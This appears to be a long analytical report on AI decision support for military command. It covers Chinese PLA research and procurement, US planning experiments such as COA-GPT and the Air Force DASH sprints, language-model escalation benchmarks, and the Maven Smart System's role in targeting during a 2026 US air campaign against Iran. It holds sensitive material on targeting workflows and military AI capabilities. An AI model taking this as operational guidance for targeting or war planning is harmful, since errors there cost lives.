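One of these was for software to help operational-level commanders plan responses to "major international and domestic events". Another was for predictions of how such events would develop. The PLA also wanted two systems for use closer to the fighting, one to correlate intelligence from several sources automatically by target location and the other to control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once. Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets, rather than choosing weapons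 or deciding when to fire.

Many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. Probasco and colleagues had no access to classified requests and could not tell whether the bidders produced anything that worked. They chose not to count requests by type because some notices were too vague and others covered several tasks. The collection therefore shows broad interest in decision support, but not how much of the effort went into it.

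Companies also advertise finished products. Defense One (2025) reported that U-Tenet, a small Chinese technology firm, has developed Tianji, a cloud-based "decision-making brain" for operational planning and intelligence analysis. According to Army Recognition's *Chinese army adopts DeepSeek to integrate AI into battlefield operations*, Reuters found PLA organisations buying and testing models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek for real-time decision support. A purchase is stronger evidence of use than a request, but the buyer may still decide not to use the product.

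### What researchers have demonstrated

At the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University, a team under the engineer Jia Chenxing built a simulated commander that leads all the services in computer war games. They modelled it on human commanders, including their personalities and flaws. The college confines it to a laboratory, Chen reported in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*. Such a program could let officers rehearse a joint campaign without assembling several headquarters, which makes it more useful for practice than for advice.

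AlphaWar, a war-gaming program from the Institute of Automation, played well enough that experienced strategists did not recognise it as a machine. It still trailed the best human players in coordinating units and using weapons, according to Chen's *Chinese AI plays war games like a human*.

Several newer projects use language models. Liu, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3 a memory and a procedure for planning a battlefield task and updating the plan over time. They report that it planned well and followed instructions. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose combining language models with older methods, such as hand-built decision rules, to make better war-game players. Cui, Gao and colleagues at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, built *Aiwu Large Model+* to interpret military terms and relay commands to crewed and uncrewed vehicles.

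*Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample answer from a command model. The answer lists the steps a commander should take to reach a decision: analyse the opponent, judge the situation and then draw up a plan. A junior officer could find these steps in a textbook, but they are much harder to carry out when two reports contradict each other and the landing starts in an hour.

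The National University of Defence Technology ran a more demanding test, on an AI agent for battalion commanders that combines language models with live battlefield data to pick out dangers and missing information. In a simulated beach landing, the researchers compared the agent with five experts who averaged 12 years' service and had researched amphibious warfare. The agent let the command team act 43 per cent faster, and under electronic jamming it recalled vital data with more than 90 per cent accuracy, according to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026).

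That headline overstates the result. Speed and recall don't measure the quality of decisions, and a team that decides 43 per cent faster may still choose the wrong beach. The five participants were experts, so the result gives little indication of how inexperienced officers would perform. A battalion landing is also a much smaller problem than coordinating a theatre's ships, aircraft and missiles.

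### What is in service

CW Pakistan describes the battalion agent as deployed and already part of a command platform. If that is accurate, the agent is the best publicly known candidate for a Chinese command adviser in real use. But the account is second-hand, and researchers can install software on a military platform without any unit relying on it.

Press reports have misread such papers before. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, and shares in Baidu, which makes one of them, fell 11.5 per cent in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024) found that the underlying paper contained no military AI and no experiment on Baidu's model. The paper had appeared in *Command Control & Simulation*, the journal that later published the battalion study.

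Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces. She adds that PLA researchers consider AI-enabled battlefield command to be far off. None of these studies documents a theatre commander using a language model to choose a course of action. This is only weak evidence that it does not happen, because the PLA would probably classify a working system.

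### Warnings from Chinese authors

Chinese specialists have written openly about what could go wrong. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed barriers to military AI. The specialists worried about how the PLA collected and managed data, and about weak standards and testing. Many also feared that untrustworthy systems could escalate a war or kill civilians and friendly troops.

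The PLA Daily writers in Takagi's survey explained why military data are difficult to learn from. Intercepted radio messages are not labelled as genuine or fake, and opponents add decoys and false signals. Models find correlations in this material without identifying the causes behind their conclusions, which also makes those conclusions hard for an officer to question. Some writers warned that ChatGPT could give only random answers on military subjects missing from its training data, and could not update itself in real time. The battalion agent's live data feed largely solves the updating problem, although the feed can also contain decoys.

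*Intelligence Enhancement and Intelligence Limitations for Class ChatGPT-Like Empowered Command and Control* concludes that ChatGPT-like tools could greatly improve intelligence work but that their limitations could have catastrophic consequences. Articles in the PLA Daily usually respond to concerns about over-reliance by arguing that the commander must make the final decision. This rule makes the commander responsible but does not help them recognise bad advice.

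False reporting by PLA units is another danger. The number of PLA Daily articles connecting AI with data quality rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, but Lim found none that considered how fear of a purge might lead officers to falsify the data. At the end of 2025 the commission's disciplinary rules warned against "fabricated training results". If a brigade reported 90 landing vehicles ready when only 60 would start, a theatre's planning software would assign all 90, and the plan would look sound until the landing. Lim notes that targeting software is much less exposed to this problem because it relies mainly on sensors.

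### Who would notice a bad answer

Inexperience can make advice both more valuable and more dangerous. Suppose two officers each make 100 decisions with help from the same software. The experienced officer corrects 60% of its wrong answers, the inexperienced officer corrects 10%, and neither rejects a right answer. The table shows the number of correct decisions in this invented case.

| Officer | Working alone | Software right 80 times | Software right 30 times |
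|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 75 | 92 | 72 |
| Inexperienced | 50 | 82 | 37 |

When the software works well, the inexperienced officer makes 32 more correct decisions than when working alone, and the experienced officer makes 17 more. If decoys or false reports cut its accuracy to 30 per cent, the inexperienced officer makes 13 fewer correct decisions than when working alone, while the experienced officer does only slightly worse. The case for giving such software to inexperienced staffs therefore depends on how often its accuracy collapses, and a capable opponent will try to make that happen.

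The published accounts of the Chinese tests do not settle whether veterans judge machine advice better than junior officers do. A better test would give both groups the same tool, plant errors in its advice, and count how many errors each group caught and how often each rejected good advice.

The PLA's habits of command could make it harder to check machine advice. Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralised decision-making may limit its use of decision support. CW Pakistan describes a cultural reluctance to take responsibility for decisions. An officer might accept a doubtful recommendation because following the software is easier to defend afterwards than overruling it.

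Simulation could give officers some of the experience they lack. Nouwens says AI-enabled simulation would train PLA forces and supply data for an eventual "command brain". Repeatedly losing simulated landings may teach an officer to recognise a plan that will fail. But if the same simulator trains the officer and the software, both may learn its mistakes. If the simulator underestimated how quickly an opponent could repair a bombed runway, the software would recommend landing too early, and the officer would probably agree.

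## Experiments with AI that drafts military plans

Some Chinese military writers hope that software will eventually turn a commander's guidance into a whole operational plan. American researchers and the US Air Force have built tools that do part of this and have compared several of them with human planners. The tools produce courses of action in seconds, but most of the tests used small battles, carefully prepared data or people working outside their speciality.

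### From a mission statement to a scored plan

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe an early planning assistant they built at the US Army's research laboratory around GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI. The user starts by typing in the mission, which in the test was to cross a river from west to east, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The user adds a description of the terrain, including the coordinates of four bridges, and a list of every unit on both sides with its type and position. One version also accepted a satellite image with the forces drawn on it.

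The model also receives standing instructions, which contain short extracts from army doctrine and the orders it may give. It can order a unit to move to a point and fight whatever it meets, or to attack one particular enemy unit, and it must give every friendly unit an order. It must also name the plan and explain why it passes most of the tests that human planners apply, such as feasibility. Because the model writes both the plan and the argument for it, somebody still needs to check its claim that the plan is feasible.

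A person then views the plan as arrows on a map and asks for changes in ordinary language. A program converts the orders into commands for a simulator. Goecks and Waytowich used a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which game units represented tanks, infantry and aircraft. A plan earned ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each friendly unit destroyed or sent back across. They generated five plans with each version of the tool and ran each plan ten times.

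Using text alone, COA-GPT scored higher on average than earlier AI methods, one of which was trained on 112,000 simulated battles. After two rounds of human comments, its best version scored within 3.4 per cent of a human expert who played the game in real time. But it lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because each unit kept its first order for the whole battle, while the human player could react.

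The comparison favors the tool in some ways. The enemy held fixed positions and flew a fixed patrol, so no plan was tested against an opponent who responded to it. The human comments also specified which units to send against the enemy's aircraft and artillery, so a person had partly designed the plans that came closest to the expert's score. Under the scoring rule, losing a tank unit and destroying one infantry unit cancel out, even though a commander might need those tanks the next day.

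### Opponents that react

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts such plans to a harder test, against a simulated enemy that predicts where the most important units will go and moves to stop them. It divides the planning among several language-model agents. One explores routes, another assesses the situation, and a third coordinates the units' actions. A validator then checks the plan against hard limits before it runs. This planning method raised mission success by 19.4 per cent over a single request to a language model and cut the cost of the operation by 41.7 per cent. The reacting enemy suppressed the planned attacks 31.8 per cent more than a rule-based one did, which suggests that tests against scripted opponents, like COA-GPT's, make plans look better than they are.

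*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) holds one side's plan fixed and generates enemy responses to it. It covers 50 scenarios, from intercepting ships to evacuating civilians. A rubric scores each response on qualities such as logistics and clarity of purpose, and a simple combat model provides a second check. But the combat model multiplies a force's strength by scores for quality and agreement with doctrine, so following doctrine automatically makes a force stronger in the simulated fight. If both checks favour a response, that is only weak evidence that it would work.

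Commanders already have related tools. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* reports that the Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026 to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and generate options from what it finds within seconds. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises a 36% saving in planning time, citing a project at the American joint commands for the Pacific and Europe. That figure comes from the vendor and measures planning speed, not the quality of the plans.

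### The Air Force's sprints

The US Air Force has compared software with people in Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Software companies and a team of military programmers built tools alongside the air battle managers who would use them. Four companies took part in the first round and six in each of the next two. Canadians joined the American operators in the first and third rounds, and Britons joined them in the third.

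The results in the table come from three official accounts. Two are by Henley, who works in public affairs for the Air Force wing that hosts the experiments: *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) and *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The third is the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*.

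| Round in 2025 | Problem set | Time | Number of options | Share judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable, from attack to rescue | Teams with tools decided seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions | Software made errors about as often as people |
| DASH 2, July | Choose the best weapon system for a target | Under 10 seconds | 30 times as many as people alone | About the same as people; one tool reached 70% |
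| DASH 3, September | Build a full course of action, with routes, fuel and supporting units | Under 1 minute, against about 19 for people | Several at once | Best tool 97%, people 48% |

In the first round, the battle managers worked through one scenario without the new tools and then a similar one with them, so some of the improvement that an assessment team found may have come from practice. In the second, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem, far more than anybody could read. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the experiments, said that the software wrote ten courses of action in about eight seconds while people wrote three in 16 minutes, but that some of the software's would not have worked.

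For the third round, the organisers mixed familiar tasks, such as planning an airstrike, with more unusual ones, such as protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. Henley does not say who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones the software had written. This matters because the headline result is the percentage of plans the judges considered "viable and tactically valid".

The experiments continued in May 2026, when the Air Force connected tools for all three tasks, so that one company's output became the next one's input, and members of the Space Force joined the crews. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the operators also served as expert evaluators, with the developers sitting directly behind them. One captain said his team had needed up to an hour for a single task and could now finish five or six in that time. According to DefenseScoop's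 *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, told reporters that data analysis was still under way.

In a later round, a Space Force officer led the crew, and the organisers changed the rules of engagement while the scenario was running. This is closer to a real campaign, in which a plan can become unlawful partway through. Software measured the crew's performance in real time, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* does not report what share of the plans were workable, so the round cannot be compared with the 2025 results on that measure.

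### Reading 97 per cent against 48

Both percentages from the third round should be read with the test conditions in mind, many of which Ohlund described in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training and gave them an hour to solve problems that involved several services. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators had about 20 pages of briefing to read beforehand, and they forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. A joint headquarters would have specialists from each service and would probably do better than 48 per cent on the same problems.

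The 97 per cent is the score of the best of several tools. Its developers had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written briefing into a form the software could use. Picking the best tool after the test also exaggerates how good it is. Suppose seven equally good tools each had an 85 per cent chance of getting any plan right, and each wrote 30 plans. Luck alone would lift the top score to about 93 per cent on average.

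The result shows that, when the data are in order, software can keep track of fuel, timing and weapon ranges in an unfamiliar problem better than a hurried crew can. That would help a joint staff, whose officers often plan with equipment from services they know less well. But Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

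Some of the other steps need the agreement of people elsewhere. Ohlund points out that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and can only prepare the option for a general. If drafting falls from 19 minutes to one but three headquarters still take two hours to approve the plan, the total time falls by about 13 per cent. The score also measures whether a plan could work, not whether it is wise. A plan may be workable even if it fires every anti-ship missile at the first wave of a landing and leaves none for the second.

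### Staff officers with a chatbot

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), an article in Military Strategy Magazine, describes a US Army War College wargame in July 2025 about the army's command in the Pacific. One team of officers used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using Donovan because of problems in earlier games. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked it for a solution. Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources.

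The players took 30 minutes to notice, and even then one of them defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe the plan had anchored the team, so that the players thought about everything afterward in terms of that first proposal. They say the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

In another exercise that month, student strategists had to propose a response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final policy was much less aggressive than the software's first recommendation. Neither the students nor the software brought up Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude from this that language models can't reason about possibilities they have no precedent for. That seems too strong, because GPT-4o's training data surely included a great deal about Taiwan. A simpler explanation is that the scenario didn't mention the island and nobody asked what the scenario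 had left out.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and they do not describe a comparable team that played without AI. The games show how a staff can go wrong with such a tool, but measuring how often this happens requires a controlled experiment like the one at West Point.

### One crisis for experts and models

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared how national security experts and language models responded to the same crisis scenario. The 214 experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president during a confrontation between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams first recommended how freely to use a new AI-enabled weapon, then planned a response after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the same briefing and told each model to simulate a whole team.

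GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the game's 21 actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The game had no correct answer, so a difference from the experts is not necessarily a mistake. A more worrying result is that GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation.

The models' simulated discussions among six officers would also have been of little use to a commander who wanted to hear a debate. Lamparth and colleagues describe the "farcical harmony" of these discussions, and found that making the imaginary advisers pacifists or aggressive sociopaths had no significant effect on the decisions.

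Newer models reason far better, but their choices can still vary greatly with the conditions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had recent models lead opposing states through nuclear crises and measured escalation on a scale where 1,000 was strategic nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peaked at 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Anthropic's Claude stayed near 850 in both. Military planners almost always have a deadline, so testing GPT-5.2 without one could be very misleading.

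Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. Some of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells planning software. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. The researchers asked each model every question five times, shuffling the options, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts.

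The researchers used a setting that allows random variation in the answers, and answering multiple-choice questions about nuclear war is very different from drafting a fuel plan. Still, a staff officer who asks a model once and gets a confident recommendation cannot know whether it would recommend the same thing a minute later. Asking several times takes little effort, and disagreement among the answers would at least show the officer that the choice is close.

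### Plans that read well and cannot work

Huang and colleagues warn that a single language model may write a plan that seems coherent but is physically impossible. One paragraph might send a squadron to bomb a port at 06:00, and another might have the same squadron protecting frigates at 06:20, with no time to land and refuel. The second DASH round produced a similar mistake. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of software that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

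Conventional software can catch many such errors if someone has entered the limits. The DASH simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers announced airfield closures and delays manually. A checking program that relied on the simulation's data would therefore have missed the cloud too.

Legal limits are harder to put into a program, because deciding whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive requires a judgement about the value of the attack. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with dilemmas such as human shields and military targets beside protected buildings. The leading commercial models mostly kept to the law, but models small enough to run on equipment in the field broke it nearly 70 per cent of the time. Having models reason explicitly before answering reduced violations.

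If a headquarters reaches its best model over a network and the enemy cuts the connection, the staff may have to fall back on a small model just when they are short of time and information.

### Ten options with one assumption

Commanders ask for several courses of action partly as insurance. If three plans each have a 30 per cent chance of failing, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three fail is less than 3 per cent. With ten such plans, it is about one in 170,000. But if all ten assume that the enemy will land on the island, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the enemy will land elsewhere, the chance that all ten fail is 30 per cent. The seven extra plans then give commanders more to read without reducing the risk.

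Software can easily produce this kind of false variety. COA-GPT's instructions require each plan to differ significantly from the others, but plans can use different bridges and still rest on the same guess about the enemy. There is also some evidence that language models explore less widely than people. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed force among several battlefields without seeing the opponent's choice. The models' strategies were less varied and less robust than the human ones. The game is abstract, but deciding where to concentrate a limited force is also a large part of campaign planning.

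A staff could ask the software to list each plan's assumptions. The staff could then group the plans by shared assumptions and ask for a plan that would work if the most important assumption were false. Generating enemy responses also helps, unless the same model plays both sides and predicts their actions in the same way.

### Losing the skill to object

Someone still has to recognise when an AI-drafted plan is bad. Claude described the errors in the second DASH round as subtle, and subtle errors take more expertise to correct. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that officers who routinely let software think for them will not build the judgement they otherwise would over a career. *The Machine Staff* adds that a headquarters may become unable to plan when its network fails.

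The argument is plausible but largely untested. A two-week sprint can't show what happens to planners over five years. A better study would train two groups of junior officers for a year, one with planning software and one without, and then test how well each group plans during a network failure and finds errors planted in a finished plan.

Some units already leave the central creative work to people. In one account published by the Modern War Institute, the plans officer developed courses of action at a map with the commander and the operations officer, and the unit used AI as "a staff coach, not a staff commander". An Army officer named Bell told Breaking Defense (2026) that he had not found AI helpful for developing courses of action, but it let his brigade send out a preliminary order in under half an hour, which left more time for wargaming. Using AI this way might strengthen a staff's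 critical skills, because the officers spend the saved time looking for weaknesses in their own plan.

Students at the US Marine Corps' staff college were far more likely to use a language model early in planning, according to Wilcox and Metcalf, two participants writing in War on the Rocks. Early use is riskier because officers know least about the problem then, and a first suggestion can anchor everything that follows. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think a problem through before they ask the software, and to stop using it if they no longer understand the plan.

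### The comparison with human staffs

Human staffs make the same mistakes without AI. More than half of the human plans in the third DASH round were judged unworkable, and the students left out Taiwan just as the software did. A general's first sketch can anchor a staff at least as firmly as a chatbot's, and junior officers may find the general harder to contradict. A fair test would therefore compare the software's errors with those of an ordinary staff working under normal conditions.

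Supporters also argue that more options widen a staff's thinking. Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) says recent American experiments with AI-assisted wargaming significantly increased the number of options planners explored. A tired staff with 16 minutes may well stop at three conventional plans, and a fourth plan drafted by AI could contain an approach nobody on the staff had considered.

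The benefit of AI planning tools depends on people having time to read what they produce. Human staffs differ from one another, so one headquarters may notice what another has missed. If every headquarters uses the same model, they may all miss the same thing, and an opponent who discovers it can exploit it against all of them.

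## The Maven Smart System in the United States' campaign against Iran

Every American joint command has licences for the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, so a weakness in it could affect all of them. The system's largest known test came in early 2026, when US Central Command, the joint command responsible for the Middle East, used it in a 38-day air campaign against Iran.

### From drone video to targeting

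The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who searched drone footage frame by frame for objects that might appear only for a moment. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) that it began with about 45 people. Developers first trained its image-recognition models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. The military introduced the models in Somalia, Iraq and Syria in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

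The early models' detection accuracy in unfamiliar terrain was below 30 per cent, and at times below 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's investigation. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, but the detection gave the ground commander no information about who was inside. The commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they had been driving home after work, but the US military rejected his claim.

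Google was the project's first AI contractor. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest, and the company let the contract expire. Palantir later became the main contractor and built the Maven Smart System, which shows the detections alongside other intelligence on one screen.

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, in a test that did not go especially well, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). The corps had its officers work alongside software engineers, and by 2022 Maven was central to how it chose and struck targets. The system had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every joint command had licences by early 2026. Quinn and colleagues report that NATO has been adopting it too.

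The military seldom discloses which strikes the software contributed to. According to Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war, the first public statement about individual strikes came from Central Command's chief technology officer, who said Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets in Iraq. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty from those strikes.

### Three services and three networks

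Maven spread while a much larger effort to connect the services was struggling. The Pentagon began Joint All-Domain Command and Control in 2019 to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter". With that connection, an army missile battery could fire at a ship that an air force aircraft had found, without anyone reading the coordinates over a radio. In 2023 the Pentagon added "Combined" to the name because it wanted to share data with other countries' forces.

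The effort is a concept for guiding purchases, and no single system carries it out. The Air Force has been building its Advanced Battle Management System, while the Army has run Project Convergence and the Navy Project Overmatch. The US Government Accountability Office's audit *Defense Command and Control* (2025) found that the services were pursuing such projects largely in isolation.

According to the auditors, data arrived in an operations centre from several systems on several displays, and analysts retyped what they needed into yet another system, a practice known as "swivel chair" analysis. They retyped it partly because the systems used different formats and held data at different levels of secrecy. Each retyping takes time and adds a chance of error, such as swapping two digits in a coordinate.

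The Pentagon had requested more than $1.4 billion for the joint effort in fiscal 2025, but it had no framework for deciding which investments supported the effort or for measuring progress. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regarded the idea of connecting every sensor to every shooter as unrealistic. Excessive classification was a major obstacle, and the officials GAO interviewed knew of nobody working on it. The effort's leaders said such problems were beyond their purview. The Pentagon accepted two of the audit's three recommendations and part of the third, and all three were still open in early 2026.

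Other auditors found related gaps. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025) recommended common standards for tagging and labelling the data that American forces share with partners. In August 2026, DefenseScoop reported a GAO finding that the Army has no detailed schedule of which units will receive its new command network in which year. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032.

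Maven avoided much of this difficulty because it did not require the services to replace their systems. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described it to Newsmax as "essentially an overlay". The army and the air force can each keep their own database while the overlay reads from both and shows the results together. The joint commands could also adopt it themselves, with help from the Pentagon's digital and AI office, so a commander who needed a shared picture this year didn't have to wait for three services to agree on a common network.

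An overlay can only show data from sources connected to it. European Command hired engineers from the contractor Booz Allen to connect its sources. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied two possible uses of such software, resupplying artillery and scheduling air sorties, and concluded that access to data was a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Much of the data sat in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. Missing data can lead to errors of omission, because a screen that draws on 150 sources looks complete even when a relevant spreadsheet is not connected.

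### What Maven shows and recommends

If a drone over Iran films a truck that may be a missile launcher, Maven can mark the truck in the video and put it on a map with satellite images, other intelligence and the positions of American units. An officer can then open it as a possible target. The software compares the available aircraft and weapons and presents options for attacking it. Once a commander has decided, systems of this kind can also format the order and send it to the relevant unit.

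Maven's users can build their own displays and change the order of the steps. One headquarters might have a lawyer review a target before anybody chooses a weapon, while another might do both at the same time. Doing both at once may save an hour, but it could also leave the lawyer reviewing a strike that everyone else already treats as settled. To know how carefully a command checks its targets, an investigator would need to see its workflow as well as the software.

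A language model lets officers question the system in ordinary English. During the Iran campaign, Maven used Anthropic's Claude. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* describes Claude as an additional reasoning layer. According to a Pentagon spokesperson, Maven can search large collections of intelligence reports, summarise them and draft courses of action. An officer looking at the truck could ask for every earlier report of a launcher within five kilometres of it. This might save hours of searching, but the officer would still need to open the reports to check how old they were and whether two of them repeated the same source.

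The Pentagon measured the model's use in tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Breaking Defense reported that peak daily use rose 4,425 per cent from one month to the next and at one point reached about 20 billion tokens. Overall use of Maven on classified networks rose by only 89 per cent. The gap suggests that much of the increase in tokens came from automated tasks or very long documents rather than a similar rise in the number of officers asking questions. Maven's users can build software agents for routine work, and an agent that rereads the same 500 reports every hour would use many tokens even if its output affected no decisions.

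Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. By his description, Maven is decision support, and US policy on autonomous weapons mainly concerns other systems. But if one system supplies the target's location, its description and the recommended weapon, everyone who checks the target during the joint targeting cycle may be relying on the same wrong information.

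### Twenty people and two thousand

The claim that 20 people did the targeting work of 2,000 compares the XVIII Airborne Corps in 2022 with the targeting staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Quinn and colleagues did not mention this 19-year gap. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite a 2024 analysis by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which also published *Beyond Targeting*.

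Drones, digital networks and digital imagery all improved in the 19 years between the two teams, so even a team without Maven in 2022 might have needed far fewer than 2,000 people. The 2003 staff were also fighting a war, with real casualties, broken equipment and an enemy trying to deceive them. To isolate Maven's contribution, an evaluator could give two present-day teams the same targets, let only one use Maven, and count the wrong targets each approved.

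The effect on checking depends on what the other 1,980 people used to do. Suppose each team processes 500 targets in a day and everyone works 12 hours. The team of 2,000 would have 48 hours of staff time for each target, and the team of 20 would have about 29 minutes. Little checking would be lost if 47 of the 48 hours had gone on retyping coordinates and looking for files, but a great deal would be lost if analysts had spent ten of them arguing about whether a building was still a barracks.

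The comparison also concerns the army's targeting process, which mostly involves artillery and missiles. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the joint process for aircraft is significantly more complex and requires 72 hours of lead time to plan and coordinate aircraft and crews. They propose using AI to shorten it, but say the tools they have in mind do not yet exist. The 20-person result is therefore a poor guide to how many people Central Command needed for the campaign against Iran, which was mainly an air war.

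### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

The campaign, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command published running totals in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), the last of which covers the period to 6 April. These totals allow a rough breakdown, although most are rounded minimums.

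| Period | Targets struck, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 13 | 5,000 | 417 |
| Days 14 to 29 | 5,000 | 313 |
| Days 30 to 38 | 2,000 | 222 |
| Whole campaign | 13,000 | 342 |

On the first day, American forces struck a target every 86 seconds on average. Over the whole campaign they struck one about every four minutes. These intervals do not measure how long an officer had to review each target, because many officers work at once. At the campaign average of 342 targets a day, 57 officers working 12-hour shifts could give each target two hours of one officer's attention, while a single officer working the same shift could give each about two minutes.

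The first day is especially hard to interpret. Planners may have prepared most of its targets weeks or months earlier, so reviews could have been longest for that day's strikes even though the strike rate was highest. But a building's use may change between an early review and the attack. The next section examines one of that day's strikes, which hit a school in Minab.

Review time was probably shortest for targets that appeared during the fighting. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that these made up more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets and that forces "immediately addressed" them, according to LatestLY's *US Iran War Over 13000 Targets Struck in Operation Epic Fury*. That is an average of at least 105 a day. Data on how long each target took to go from first detection to approval, and on how many targets officers rejected, would show far more about how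 targets were checked than the campaign total does. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what Maven had produced during the war.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who believes the review windows were "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. His view is plausible, particularly for the 4,000, but he gave no measured times.

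### Faster warnings to aircrews

Central Command defends the software mostly on the grounds of speed. Cooper said in March that AI tools could turn processes that had taken hours, and sometimes days, into seconds, so that leaders could make better decisions before the enemy reacted. These gains apply to individual tasks and, as with the planning tools, the whole process speeds up much less if review and approval still take hours.

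The most specific benefit on record was for aircrews and came from outside Central Command. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators in May 2026 that Iranian threats detected by intelligence agencies had put drones and other aircraft at risk from the first day of the campaign. The intelligence was top secret, and people needed 20 to 30 minutes to get it to a cockpit or a drone's control station. A small team used AI tools to convert it to the lower "secret" level and deliver it in two or three seconds, according to Air Force Times' *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026). Conley did not identify the tool as Maven.

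An aircraft flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 100 to 150 kilometres in the time the old process took, so a warning could easily arrive after the aircraft had passed the missile battery. Automatic delivery is easier to justify for warnings than for targeting, because a crew that acts on a false warning makes a detour, whereas one that acts on a false target may kill people. This holds only if crews do not assume that airspace is safe when no warning appears. Automatic delivery also removes a person who might have noticed that a message revealed an intelligence source. Conley said that people stayed "on the loop" as supervisors.

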